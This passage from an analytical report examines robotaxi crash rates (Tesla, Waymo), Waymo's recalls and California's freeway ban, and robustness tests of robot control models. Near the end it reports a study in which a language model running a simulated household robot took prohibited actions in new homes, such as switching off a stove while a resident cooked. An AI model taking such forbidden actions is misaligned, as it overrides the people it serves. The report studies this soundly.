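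The comparison can also go the other way, by adding unreported crashes to the human figure. Tesla cites federal estimates that police never hear of 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries. It also notes that damage-only crashes made up about 71.7% of a national police-reported sample in 2023. Applied to the IIHS benchmark, these shares give

damage only: 4.06 × 0.717 / 0.40 = 7.3
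injury: 4.06 × 0.283 / 0.68 = 1.7
total: 9.0 per million miles

Tesla's rate of 18 is twice that, but its lower limit of 8.2 is just below it. So the robotaxis may have crashed about as often as human drivers or a few times as often, but the data don't support the ninefold figure. The data also cover the software and a monitor working together, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the monitors prevented.

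### Driverless miles in 2026

Tesla began running robotaxis without monitors on January 22, 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a commentary critical of the company, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal data through September, 19 with a monitor and 24 without. It puts the driverless mileage at nearly 2 million miles.

| Period | Monitor in the car | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles (95% interval) |
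|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–November 2025 | Yes | 9 | 500,000 | 18 (8.2 to 34) |
| Same, with Fortune's mileage | Yes | 9 | 700,000 | 13 (5.9 to 24) |
| July 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Yes | 14 | 800,000 | 17.5 (9.6 to 29) |
| January 22 to September 2026 | No | 24 | About 2 million | 12 (7.7 to 18) |

The crash rate of Tesla's driverless robotaxis appears to have fallen, although crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Motorhead argues from those counts that the robotaxis are getting worse, but mileage rose faster. Tesla claimed a total of 380,000 driverless miles in late July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and one million on September 3 (Teslarati, 2026, *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*). That works out to about 24 crashes per million miles up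 to late July, 15 over the next six weeks and 6 in the rest of September. These rates are approximate because the crash and mileage dates don't line up exactly, and late reports could add to the September count.

Waymo is the fairest comparison for these miles, because both companies file under the same rules and neither has a human in the car to step in. The Los Angeles Times put Waymo's 2026 rate at fewer than six reported crashes per million miles, about half of Tesla's 12 and below the lower limit of Tesla's interval. Tesla's 43 crashes happened at low speeds, with a median pre-crash speed of 1 mile per hour and a maximum of 29, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026). Reyes found that 15 of the 35 Texas crashes through August, with and without monitors, involved fixed objects. Other drivers' mistakes explain few crashes of that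 kind.

Tesla now publishes some exposure data on a robotaxi safety page, which Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) describes. The page lists 3.1 million driverless miles to October 18: 2.1 million in Austin, 608,000 in Dallas, 226,000 in Houston and the rest in Florida. This partly addresses Reyes's objection about missing mileage, but the breakdown covers a different period from his crash counts, so dividing his counts by these miles would not give a crash rate for any city.

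| Event, to October 18 | Tesla's count | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Chance of no events at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with an injury | 0 | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Airbag deployment | 0 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0 | 0.52 | 59% |

The pedestrian result is very weak evidence because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would probably have hit no pedestrians either. The airbag result is stronger. The injury result looks strongest, but Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. The company left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and the SUV's occupant went to a hospital.

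Tesla's estimate for human drivers works out to 2.9 injury collisions per million miles, close to the 3.25 that Waymo uses for Austin, which counts crashes regardless of fault. Tesla may therefore be comparing its own first-contact crashes with all human crashes. Motorhead's count through September includes one driverless injury crash in nearly 2 million miles, a rate of 0.5 per million miles with an interval of 0.01 to 2.8. On this broader count, Tesla's driverless cars still appear to injure people less often than human drivers do, but the difference is only slightly larger than chance could explain. The driverless cars also avoid highways.

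On December 2, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total included supervised miles or testing before paid rides began. Dividing the 43 crashes by the new total gives 4.3 per million miles, about a third of the driverless rate, but this combines different periods and probably different kinds of driving.

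### Crashes with a remote driver

In five of the crashes, an employee somewhere else was driving the robotaxi.

| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Metal fence, after mounting a curb | 8 |
| January 2026, Austin | Construction barricade | 9 |
| May 2026, Houston | Hidden tree stump | 2 |
| August 2026, Austin | Dumpster | 1 |
| August 2026, Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 |

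The fence collision caused a minor injury. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff advise the software but don't drive, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Waymo has a tool for moving a stuck car forward at 2 miles per hour, but has used it only in training.

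Tesla marked its automated system as engaged in all five crashes, so they count toward the service's crash rate, but they provide little evidence of how well the software drives. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took over, which suggests there were situations the software could not handle.

Crash reports include only crashes, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision doesn't show how risky remote driving is. Judging that risk would also require the number of times remote operators took control without hitting anything, which Tesla doesn't disclose.

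### What the redactions hid

For most of its robotaxi service's first year, Tesla was the only automated vehicle operator to have NHTSA withhold all of its crash narratives. Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if the information became public. In May 2026 it released all 17 narratives it had filed by then.

The narratives partly helped Tesla's reputation, since Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that most of the crashes were not the system's fault. But the narratives also revealed the first two crashes with remote drivers. Nobody could have found these in the data fields, because Tesla had entered "None" as the operator in both.

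Narratives also let outsiders check a report for contradictions. In its narrative of a June 2026 crash in Austin, Tesla wrote that the robotaxi stopped before an SUV reversed into it, but the data field for the robotaxi's movement is "Backing". Outsiders can also use narratives to find recurring failures. A robotaxi hit a metal chain while turning into an Austin parking lot in September 2025, and another did the same in Dallas in May 2026. If the narratives had been withheld, the IIHS test of whether a reasonable person would have called the police could not have been applied to Tesla.

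Tesla still withholds narratives for crashes it files as Level 2. These include four September crashes of its purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, with test drivers aboard. In one, a Cybercab hit a passenger car at 53 miles per hour on a Philadelphia highway, with injuries listed as unknown. Another, in Austin, put someone in a hospital. Outsiders cannot tell who caused either crash or what the software was doing. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) notes that Tesla's robotaxi safety figures exclude these test cars.

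### Tesla's supervised driving

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the Level 2 system in Tesla owners' cars, has driven far more miles than the robotaxis. In November 2025, Tesla claimed about 5 million miles per major collision and 1.5 million per minor one (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). Tesla's chief financial officer reportedly called cars using the system "10x safer" than human-driven ones.

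In a June letter, Senators Markey and Blumenthal dispute the comparison behind such claims (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag deployed, but for other cars it counted crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category. Suppose human-driven cars have 2 tow-away crashes and 1 airbag crash per million miles, and Teslas have 0.5 airbag crashes. Teslas would then crash half as often by the same measure, but this method would make it look like a quarter as often.

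Tesla replies that, of three federal databases, the tow-away one is the closest match to its own definition of a major collision. The senators argue that a separate federal airbag category would have matched better, and on this point they are right. The mismatch also carries over into Tesla's other comparisons, because it estimates the national rate of minor collisions from the major one:

US minor rate = US major rate × (minor / major collisions in manually driven Teslas)

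It splits the national rate between highways and other roads in a similar way. An inflated major rate therefore inflates all of them.

The letter makes two more objections to the crash count. Tesla includes a crash only if the system was on within five seconds of it, compared with 30 seconds under the federal order, and a crash that destroys the car's communications may never reach Tesla's database. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety specialist, dismisses the claims in *New Tesla FSD safety data* as "marketing puffery".

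Tesla's better argument is that the most direct comparison is with manually driven Teslas, which are similar cars and send data in the same way. This avoids comparing Teslas with the average American car, which is much older, and crashes that go unrecorded because communications fail should affect both groups. The advantage is also much smaller. EVWire reports that Tesla's 2025 figures show 45% fewer major collisions on highways, 69% fewer on arterial roads, 50% fewer on urban roads and 40% fewer on local streets. Expressed as multiples, which Tesla prefers for its headlines, these are improvements of 1.7 to 3.2 times. Even these figures may be too high, because owners choose when to switch the system on, and a crash more than five seconds after they take over counts against manual driving.

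The mix of roads also affects the crash rate. According to Motorhead, the share of supervised miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. If those roads were twice as dangerous per mile as highways, the change would raise the overall crash rate by only about 4%. From the first nine months of 2025 to the same period in 2026, federal reports of Tesla driver-assistance crashes with an airbag deployment rose much more, by 160% on highways, to 536, and by 186% elsewhere, to 414. More driving must explain part of that rise, but the federal data don't show how much, and they also include Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system.

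### Zoox, Apollo Go and driverless trucks

Zoox had 18 crashes in California in 2026 by the time of the Los Angeles Times count, which gives no mileage, so it can't be used to calculate a crash rate. Zoox would have needed to drive about 3 million miles in the state to match Waymo's raw rate of six crashes per million miles. California's annual test-mileage reports may allow a rough estimate later, but the cars have a driver in them for many of those miles.

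The US crash data can't be used to calculate a crash rate for Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, because the federal order doesn't cover crashes in China. A rate would require a crash count with a stated definition, as well as total rides or kilometers. Comparing that rate with human drivers' would require a benchmark for the same Chinese cities. Even a complete crash count would leave out failures like the one in Wuhan, where at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the road, according to Engadget.

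The federal order covers driverless trucks on US public roads, but its reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate for them either. Trucks that drive mostly on freeways should have fewer crashes per mile than taxis in a city center, but their crashes are likely to be worse. The benchmark would therefore have to be human truck drivers on the same routes.

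## Recalls and investigations: failures in unfamiliar conditions

A fleet's average crash rate shows little about how its cars handle situations they rarely encounter. Recall filings are more useful here because each one describes a particular situation and how the software handled it. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles or their software must file a recall report with NHTSA. Waymo owns its whole fleet and usually fixes a defect by sending new software to every car, so robotaxi recalls seldom require a workshop visit.

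Waymo writes these reports itself, so the causes in them are its own explanations. According to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, the June 2026 recall was the company's sixth. Two more followed in November. The number of recalls is a poor measure of danger, because Waymo filed one after a single event and another after thirteen. The table covers the five most recent recalls.

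| Scene and recall number | Cars | Known events | Temporary restriction | Fix | Later failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus (25E084) | 3,067 | 12 citations | None listed | Software, November 5–17, 2025 | Yes, in Austin and Atlanta |
| Flooded faster road (26E026) | 3,791 | 1 | Weather limits and map changes, April 20, 2026 | Still in development at filing | Yes, in Atlanta and San Francisco |
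| Freeway construction zone (26E035) | 3,871 | 13 | Freeway limits in April, again from May 19 | Software, June 16–29, 2026 | Yes, from October |
| Closed freeway lane (26E086) | 4,488 | 11 | Narrower domain on November 6, then no freeways | None by November 30 | 3 of the 11 came after November 6 |
| Officer directing traffic (26E087) | 4,488 | 1 collision | None reported | Software, mid-September to November 6, 2026 | None reported |

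### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. A software feature keeps the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses. The feature predates August 2025, when Waymo released software with a different method of predicting what other road users would do. Using those predictions, the system sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. The system had recognized the bus correctly, but it ranked getting out of the way above waiting.

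The first known case occurred on September 22, soon after Waymo deployed the release widely, and by November 17 the company had updated every car. Waymo linked the fault to 12 police citations but no collisions. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the Austin school district described one case in which a Waymo passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

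This is only partly a case of distribution shift, since stopped school buses are common and the streets of Austin had not changed. Waymo had changed one part of its software, so another part received predictions unlike those it had received before. The fleet had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the faulty release, so those miles did not reveal the fault.

The violations continued after the update. Austin's count rose from 20 in early December to 23 by late January, and Atlanta's rose from six to nine (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Waymo may have fixed only one of several causes, since it linked 12 citations to the fault, but the two districts had recorded 26 violations by early December. Atlanta's nine violations also date back to May 2025, which suggests that at least one happened before the August release.

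In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the remedy covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true if most of the later violations happened before March, or if police did not issue a citation each time. Schools were also closed for part of the time since March.

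NHTSA is also examining how Waymo's cars behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, after one hit a child in Santa Monica in January. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has about 18% of the energy of one at 14 mph, because energy rises with the square of speed. But Waymo presumably assumed that the human would also have approached at 17 mph, which may have been too fast.

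### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the system detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed and kept going. In the school bus incidents, too, the software detected the hazard but responded too weakly.

The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. Soon afterward, another Waymo still drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and in May the company paused service there and in four Texas cities.

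On November 18, a storm brought 2.31 inches of rain to downtown San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918. At least five Waymos got stuck on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger sat in a flooded intersection for half an hour before remote staff got the car into the right-hand lane. (Infobae describes them as maneuvering it from a distance. Since Waymo says its staff advise the software but do not drive, they probably gave it a path to follow.)

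In April, the car drove into floodwater when it should have stopped. In San Francisco, cars stopped where they blocked other traffic, including one in the middle of a flooded crosswalk. Software that treats more puddles as impassable will drive into fewer floods but block more streets. Judging water depth more accurately would reduce both errors.

Waymo halted its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on November 23, before the next storm (*Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). That was sensible, but it means the fleet's record doesn't include driving in such storms, just as it doesn't include snow.

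### Freeway construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 times that Waymo cars entered construction zones in spring 2026. One car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past closure signs on Phoenix ramps that the software had not recognized. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognize and respond to closures.

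On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the report, the software may have either failed to recognize the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards than to staying out of the zone. In the second case, a car might swerve away from slow traffic into a lane that looks empty because workers have closed it.

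Roadworks are also hard because a robotaxi relies partly on a detailed map that its operator made beforehand. When a crew moves the lanes, the map no longer matches the sensor data, and the software has to work out the new layout from cones, temporary barriers and workers' gestures.

In May, Elliot Slade was in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone with police behind it. "There were lights going on. Police in the distance, and it sped up," he said in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

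Waymo stopped freeway driving on May 19 and updated the software between June 16 and 29. The new version was meant to recognize construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it detected a possible one. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on June 25, before all of its cars had the update.

The failures recurred between October 1 and November 6, when eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes. On November 6, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain to keep cars away from freeway closures. Three days later, three more cars drove through coned-off roadworks, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 cases.

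At the earlier rate of eight entries in 37 days, three days would average 0.65 entries. The three on November 9 may have involved the same closure, so they don't prove that the restriction was useless, but there is no sign that it worked. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates another group of three, on Route 101 near Burlingame, to November 5. If that date is right, six cars entered closures within five days, but the two groups may have been confused because each had three cars.

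A restriction of this kind depends on knowing where the closures are:

entries = closures on the fleet's routes × share that the restriction misses × chance that a car drives in

Suppose that, without a restriction, the fleet would meet 1,000 closures in a month and drive into 2% of them, or 20. A restriction that keeps cars away from 90% of closures cuts this to two, but the cars are still as likely to enter any closure they meet. If crews put up many closures at short notice and the restriction keeps cars away from only half, they will enter ten.

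Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, wrote in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that such restrictions "are hard to pull off in practice". He cited the buses, the floods and the spring construction zones, saying that in each case Waymo kept driving after a quick fix and then had more incidents. He wrote this after the June recall, and the events of November 9 support his view.

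Some road closures don't appear on any map. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes traffic breaks, in which police cars switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. On November 6, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco didn't slow down for a traffic break and tried to pass it, briefly using the shoulder. This could have been deadly if workers had been on the road ahead, relying on the police to keep it clear. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California, but slowed down for the first one anyway.

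### An officer hidden from view

The only collision among the events in these five recalls happened on May 8, 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo recognized an officer's signal to stop and stopped. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. Once the intersection looked clear, the car drove on without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* gives this sequence, based on Waymo's filing.

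The software recognized the officer's signal but stopped treating it as binding once the officer was out of sight. A test that checked only whether the car stops when an officer raises a hand would have missed the fault. The failure occurs only when an officer, an obstructed view and a gap in traffic come in the right order, which is probably rare in ordinary driving.

Waymo began sending out the fix in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on November 6, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The school bus fix was much faster, with less than two months between the first known case and the last update.

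### Why one fault appears across a whole fleet

An earlier recall shows how failures in a fleet differ from human errors. A tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with the pickup's front end sticking out into the next lane. A Waymo wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck kept driving, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup, according to CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024). Both Waymos ran the same software, so a situation that led one to make this error was likely to lead the other to make it too. Two human drivers could also have misjudged the pickup, but their mistakes would have been largely independent.

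An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 500 vehicles pass each lane closure and on average 1% of them wrongly drive in. Human drivers make this mistake separately, so each closure gets about five entries, with a standard deviation of

√(500 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 2.2

Now suppose that all 500 vehicles run identical software, which misreads one closure in a hundred, and that every vehicle passing that closure drives in. The average is still five entries per closure, but 99 closures get none and one gets 500. The standard deviation becomes

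500 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 50

A work crew can prepare for a few cars straying into its work zone each night, but not for many in a row. With real fleets, the number falls somewhere in between, because each car arrives from a slightly different position and in different traffic.

Waymo's 13 construction-zone entries were clustered on three days, with one, five and seven entries. If the entries had been independent and spread at random over April and May, the chance of even one day with five or more would have been about 1 in 12,000, and there were two such days. The usual Poisson interval for 13 events would therefore be too narrow, because it assumes independence. Treating the three days as the independent events is safer, but three events are consistent with an expected number anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8.

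Shared software also has the large advantage that a company can correct a fault across its fleet faster than anyone could retrain human drivers. Waymo corrected the school bus fault in more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks. But the August release had spread the fault through the fleet in the same way. Each new version may drive differently, so miles driven on earlier versions are only indirect evidence of its safety.

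### Blackouts and overloaded remote staff

Cars can also fail together because they depend on the same remote staff. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars blocked intersections until the company paused the service. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. During the outage, so many cars sent requests at once that staff were slow to respond.

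The arithmetic of such a backlog is simple. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours and that each request takes one minute. That makes about eight requests a minute, so eight employees are busy on average and a staff of 20 has plenty of slack. In a blackout, each car asks after every ten minutes of driving. The staff can still answer only 20 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every

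1,000 / 20 = 50 minutes

A car spends ten of those 50 minutes driving, one getting help and 39 waiting. At any moment, about 780 of the 1,000 cars are stopped in the road waiting for help. A setup that worked well on normal days breaks down because so many cars need help at the same time, even though they drive no worse than before.

The operator could hire more staff, take cars off the road as soon as requests start to accumulate, or let the software cross more dark intersections without staff approval. The last option would clear the streets fastest, but it removes a check when conditions are unusual.

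In Wuhan, China, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road during a single disruption. A hundred cars are very unlikely to break down separately at the same time, so they probably lost something they all relied on, such as a server, a network connection or a piece of software. Stopping suddenly is safer than driving on without a system the car needs, but a hundred stopped cars can trap passengers and delay ambulances.

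### Why these events give no failure rate

The recall reports give counts of events, but nobody outside Waymo can turn them into a rate because the company does not publish its freeway miles. A fleet total of 25 million miles between October 1 and November 9 is plausible, since the company added about 50 million between its last two safety updates. At that total, the 11 entries amount to 8.8 per million freeway miles if 5% of the miles were on freeways, or 2.2 if 20% were. The number of closures encountered would be a better denominator than miles, but Waymo has not published that either.

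There is no human rate for comparison, though people also drive into coned-off lanes and past stopped school buses, and they drown in flooded cars. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses, but the report does not give the figures. The company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the November update had made the cars better than human drivers at this, but he gave no figures either. He later said the cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. If that is right, a few dozen known violations in a school year would be a small share, but an "encounter" may include moving buses.

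The counts also depend on how incidents were detected. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, so the district could document its cases. Many other places may have no such cameras, and NHTSA considered it highly likely that earlier incidents had gone unnoticed. Only Waymo can search its logs for the same behavior. The freeway counts come from the company and are probably more complete than the school bus counts, but nobody else has checked them.

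Finally, these errors hurt almost no one. This is compatible with Waymo's low average crash rates, since a few dozen harmless errors barely affect an average over hundreds of millions of miles. But it is weak evidence that the errors are safe. By the rule of three, 24 freeway entries without an injury would still be consistent with an injury rate as high as one in eight entries. In a work zone, such an injury could easily kill a worker.

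### California's freeway ban and Waymo's reply

On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from running its driverless cars on the state's freeways, and it announced the order on November 17. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where there were workers, vehicles and equipment. It stressed that the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May.

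The order applies only in California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. This was its second freeway pause since the service began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Waymo described the two November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach to validating and refining our technology", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. This is partly true, because no developer can foresee every situation, and a company that looks hard for faults and reports them will have more recalls than one that doesn't. The flood recall followed an incident involving a single empty car, and Waymo restricted the fleet the same day.

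Validation normally means checking that a product works before the public relies on it, but in these cases members of the public encountered the failures first, including a student in the road in Austin and a couple on a Bay Area freeway. The repeated failures are even harder to explain as routine. Waymo said it had fixed the school bus problem, but more violations followed. It returned to freeways after a software update meant to solve the construction problem, and 11 more cars drove into closed lanes. The DMV had good reason to stop accepting Waymo's assurances about freeways, even though no one was injured. The evidence on school buses is more mixed, because the months without a citation suggest that later updates may have worked.

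Waymo still had no final fix for closed lanes by November 30, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Its driverless cars still make more than half a million trips a week on city streets, and the company is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

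## Controlled tests of changed conditions

In a controlled test, researchers create the condition themselves and count every attempt, whereas recall reports don't show how many floods and construction zones Waymo's cars handled correctly. Researchers usually change one thing at a time, such as the camera angle, and compare success rates with and without the change. Many of these tests use simulated robot arms because a run costs little and nobody can get hurt.

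### How robot control models learn

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on pictures and text, then train it to copy demonstrations recorded by people operating robots remotely. *π0.5* (2025) describes one such model from the US company Physical Intelligence. Its training data included about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing chores in roughly 100 homes, plus recordings from fixed arms and laboratory robots, and material from the web. For the last stage of training, the company kept only successful robot recordings. The finished model sends target positions to the arms 50 times a second, and no separate software plans a path or detects collisions. Its successor, described in *π0.7* (2026), also learns from failed attempts and human interventions.

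### Moving the camera, the robot or the object

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Its test tasks are nearly identical to its training tasks, so a model can score above 90% by memorizing movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved the objects away from their usual places. Two models, OpenVLA and π0, failed every time when the shift exceeded 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 reached that point at about 0.4. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual spot. Replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed the robot's movement.

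*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Its test set contains 10,030 task variants, according to *DIVA* (2026). The table gives success rates for three of the models.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera moved | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Robot starts in another pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
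| Objects moved or added | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Instruction reworded | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |

When the external camera moves, a second camera on the robot's wrist helps a lot, because it travels with the hand and still has a close view of the object. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeded only 16.8% of the time after the external camera moved.

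The results for reworded instructions overstate how well the models follow language, since rewording has little effect on a model that hardly uses its instructions. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with a blank instruction as with the original one. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the models tended to reach for the original object. Such a robot may therefore not follow a spoken correction from people working near it.

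Newer models do much better on this test. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.8% across all the changes, compared with 98.2% without them and 96.2% when only the starting pose changes. In the same comparison, π0.5 scores 85.7% overall. Changes in camera position remain harder. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) scores 98.3% under lighting changes but 69.7% under camera changes. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that loses less than two percentage points under changes in lighting, background or noise, but falls from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moves. On the LIBERO-PRO tasks with new initial states, the system in *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) succeeded in 18 of 42 runs, and in 22 of 42 after extra training, a gain that could be due to chance.

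### Stronger disturbances

The size of a change matters as much as its kind. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 93,800 simulated runs, using 22 disturbances at three strengths. Success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without disturbances and from 40% to 63% with them. π0.5 fell from 97.0% to 62.7%, and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 fell from 95.0% to 57.4%.

The next table shows the share of its normal success rate that each model kept under some of the worst disturbances. For example, a model whose success rate falls from 90% to 45% keeps half.

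| Disturbance | Average of seven models | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the image covered | 33% | 23% | 44% |
| Errors in the measured hand position | 39% | 29% | 51% |
| Motion blur | 46% | 2% | 69% |
| Commands carried out late | 48% | 42% | 59% |
| Irrelevant text added to the instruction | 49% | 0.4% | 72% |

π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success rate under mild blur, 36% under medium blur, and 0.5% under strong blur, where it succeeded once in 200 runs. Another model, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% at all three strengths. A buyer who tested both models only under mild blur would miss this difference.

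π0.5 scores 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus and 62.7% here because the disturbances differ, so neither number is its success rate in service. Chen and colleagues gave all 22 disturbances equal weight, but a real workplace would not. If one of them affected only 5% of the runs, and each was equally likely, π0.5 would succeed in

0.95 × 97.0% + 0.05 × 62.7% = 95.3%

of all runs, and the disturbed 5% would produce about 40% of all failures.

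### Real robots in unfamiliar places

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data, with ten trials per task. It scored the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink would score about 50%. In mock homes, performance generally rose as the company increased the number of training locations from 3 to 104. The final model did about as well as one trained in the test homes, which suggests that varied training can replace much of the training in the homes where a robot will be used. *WLA³* (2026) reports a success rate of 81.9% for a newer model on six real-robot tasks with changed object positions, lighting and backgrounds, compared with 66.2% for π0.5.

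The developers who ran those tests chose the tasks themselves. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead let evaluators at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, set tasks using whatever objects were there. Two unnamed AI systems then tried each task on the same robot. Across the 5,699 comparisons, none of the eight systems succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task. The success rate was 30.7% on the easiest tasks and 0.4% on the hardest.

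The researchers also gave five of the models 100 demonstrations of each of 20 fixed tasks, recorded at the test site. The best model then succeeded in 82% to 94% of trials on each of three types of robot arm. Practice probably explains much of the improvement, but not all of it, because the tasks differed from those in the open test. Even with practice, five models failed all 625 attempts on the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid. Each model made 25 attempts at each of five tasks, such as carrying a box.

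Evaluators stopped testing two of the 100 combinations of model and task early for safety reasons, one after a single trial and the other after nine. A success rate alone would not distinguish a robot that stands still from one that somebody has to stop.

*Habilis-β* (2026) describes a way to measure how often a robot needs human help. The robot repeats a job for an hour, and every missed time limit or emergency stop counts as an intervention. If every failed attempt needed help, people would have to intervene in 69% of the easiest tasks in the open test. The best fine-tuned model on the two-armed robot failed 6.4% of the time. At one attempt a minute, that would be about four interventions an hour.

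Moving a robot to a new home can also lead to behavior not seen in the familiar one. *HomeLoop* (2026) moved a simulated household robot, controlled by the language model Gemma, from one house to ten others. Across 174 combinations of home and task that a scripted program could complete, Gemma's success rate fell from 60.3% to 42.0%, with 40 successes lost and 8 gained. Gemma also took prohibited actions in 15 runs, compared with none in the first house. In seven of eight homes, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking.

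### Humanoids that walk, fall and get up

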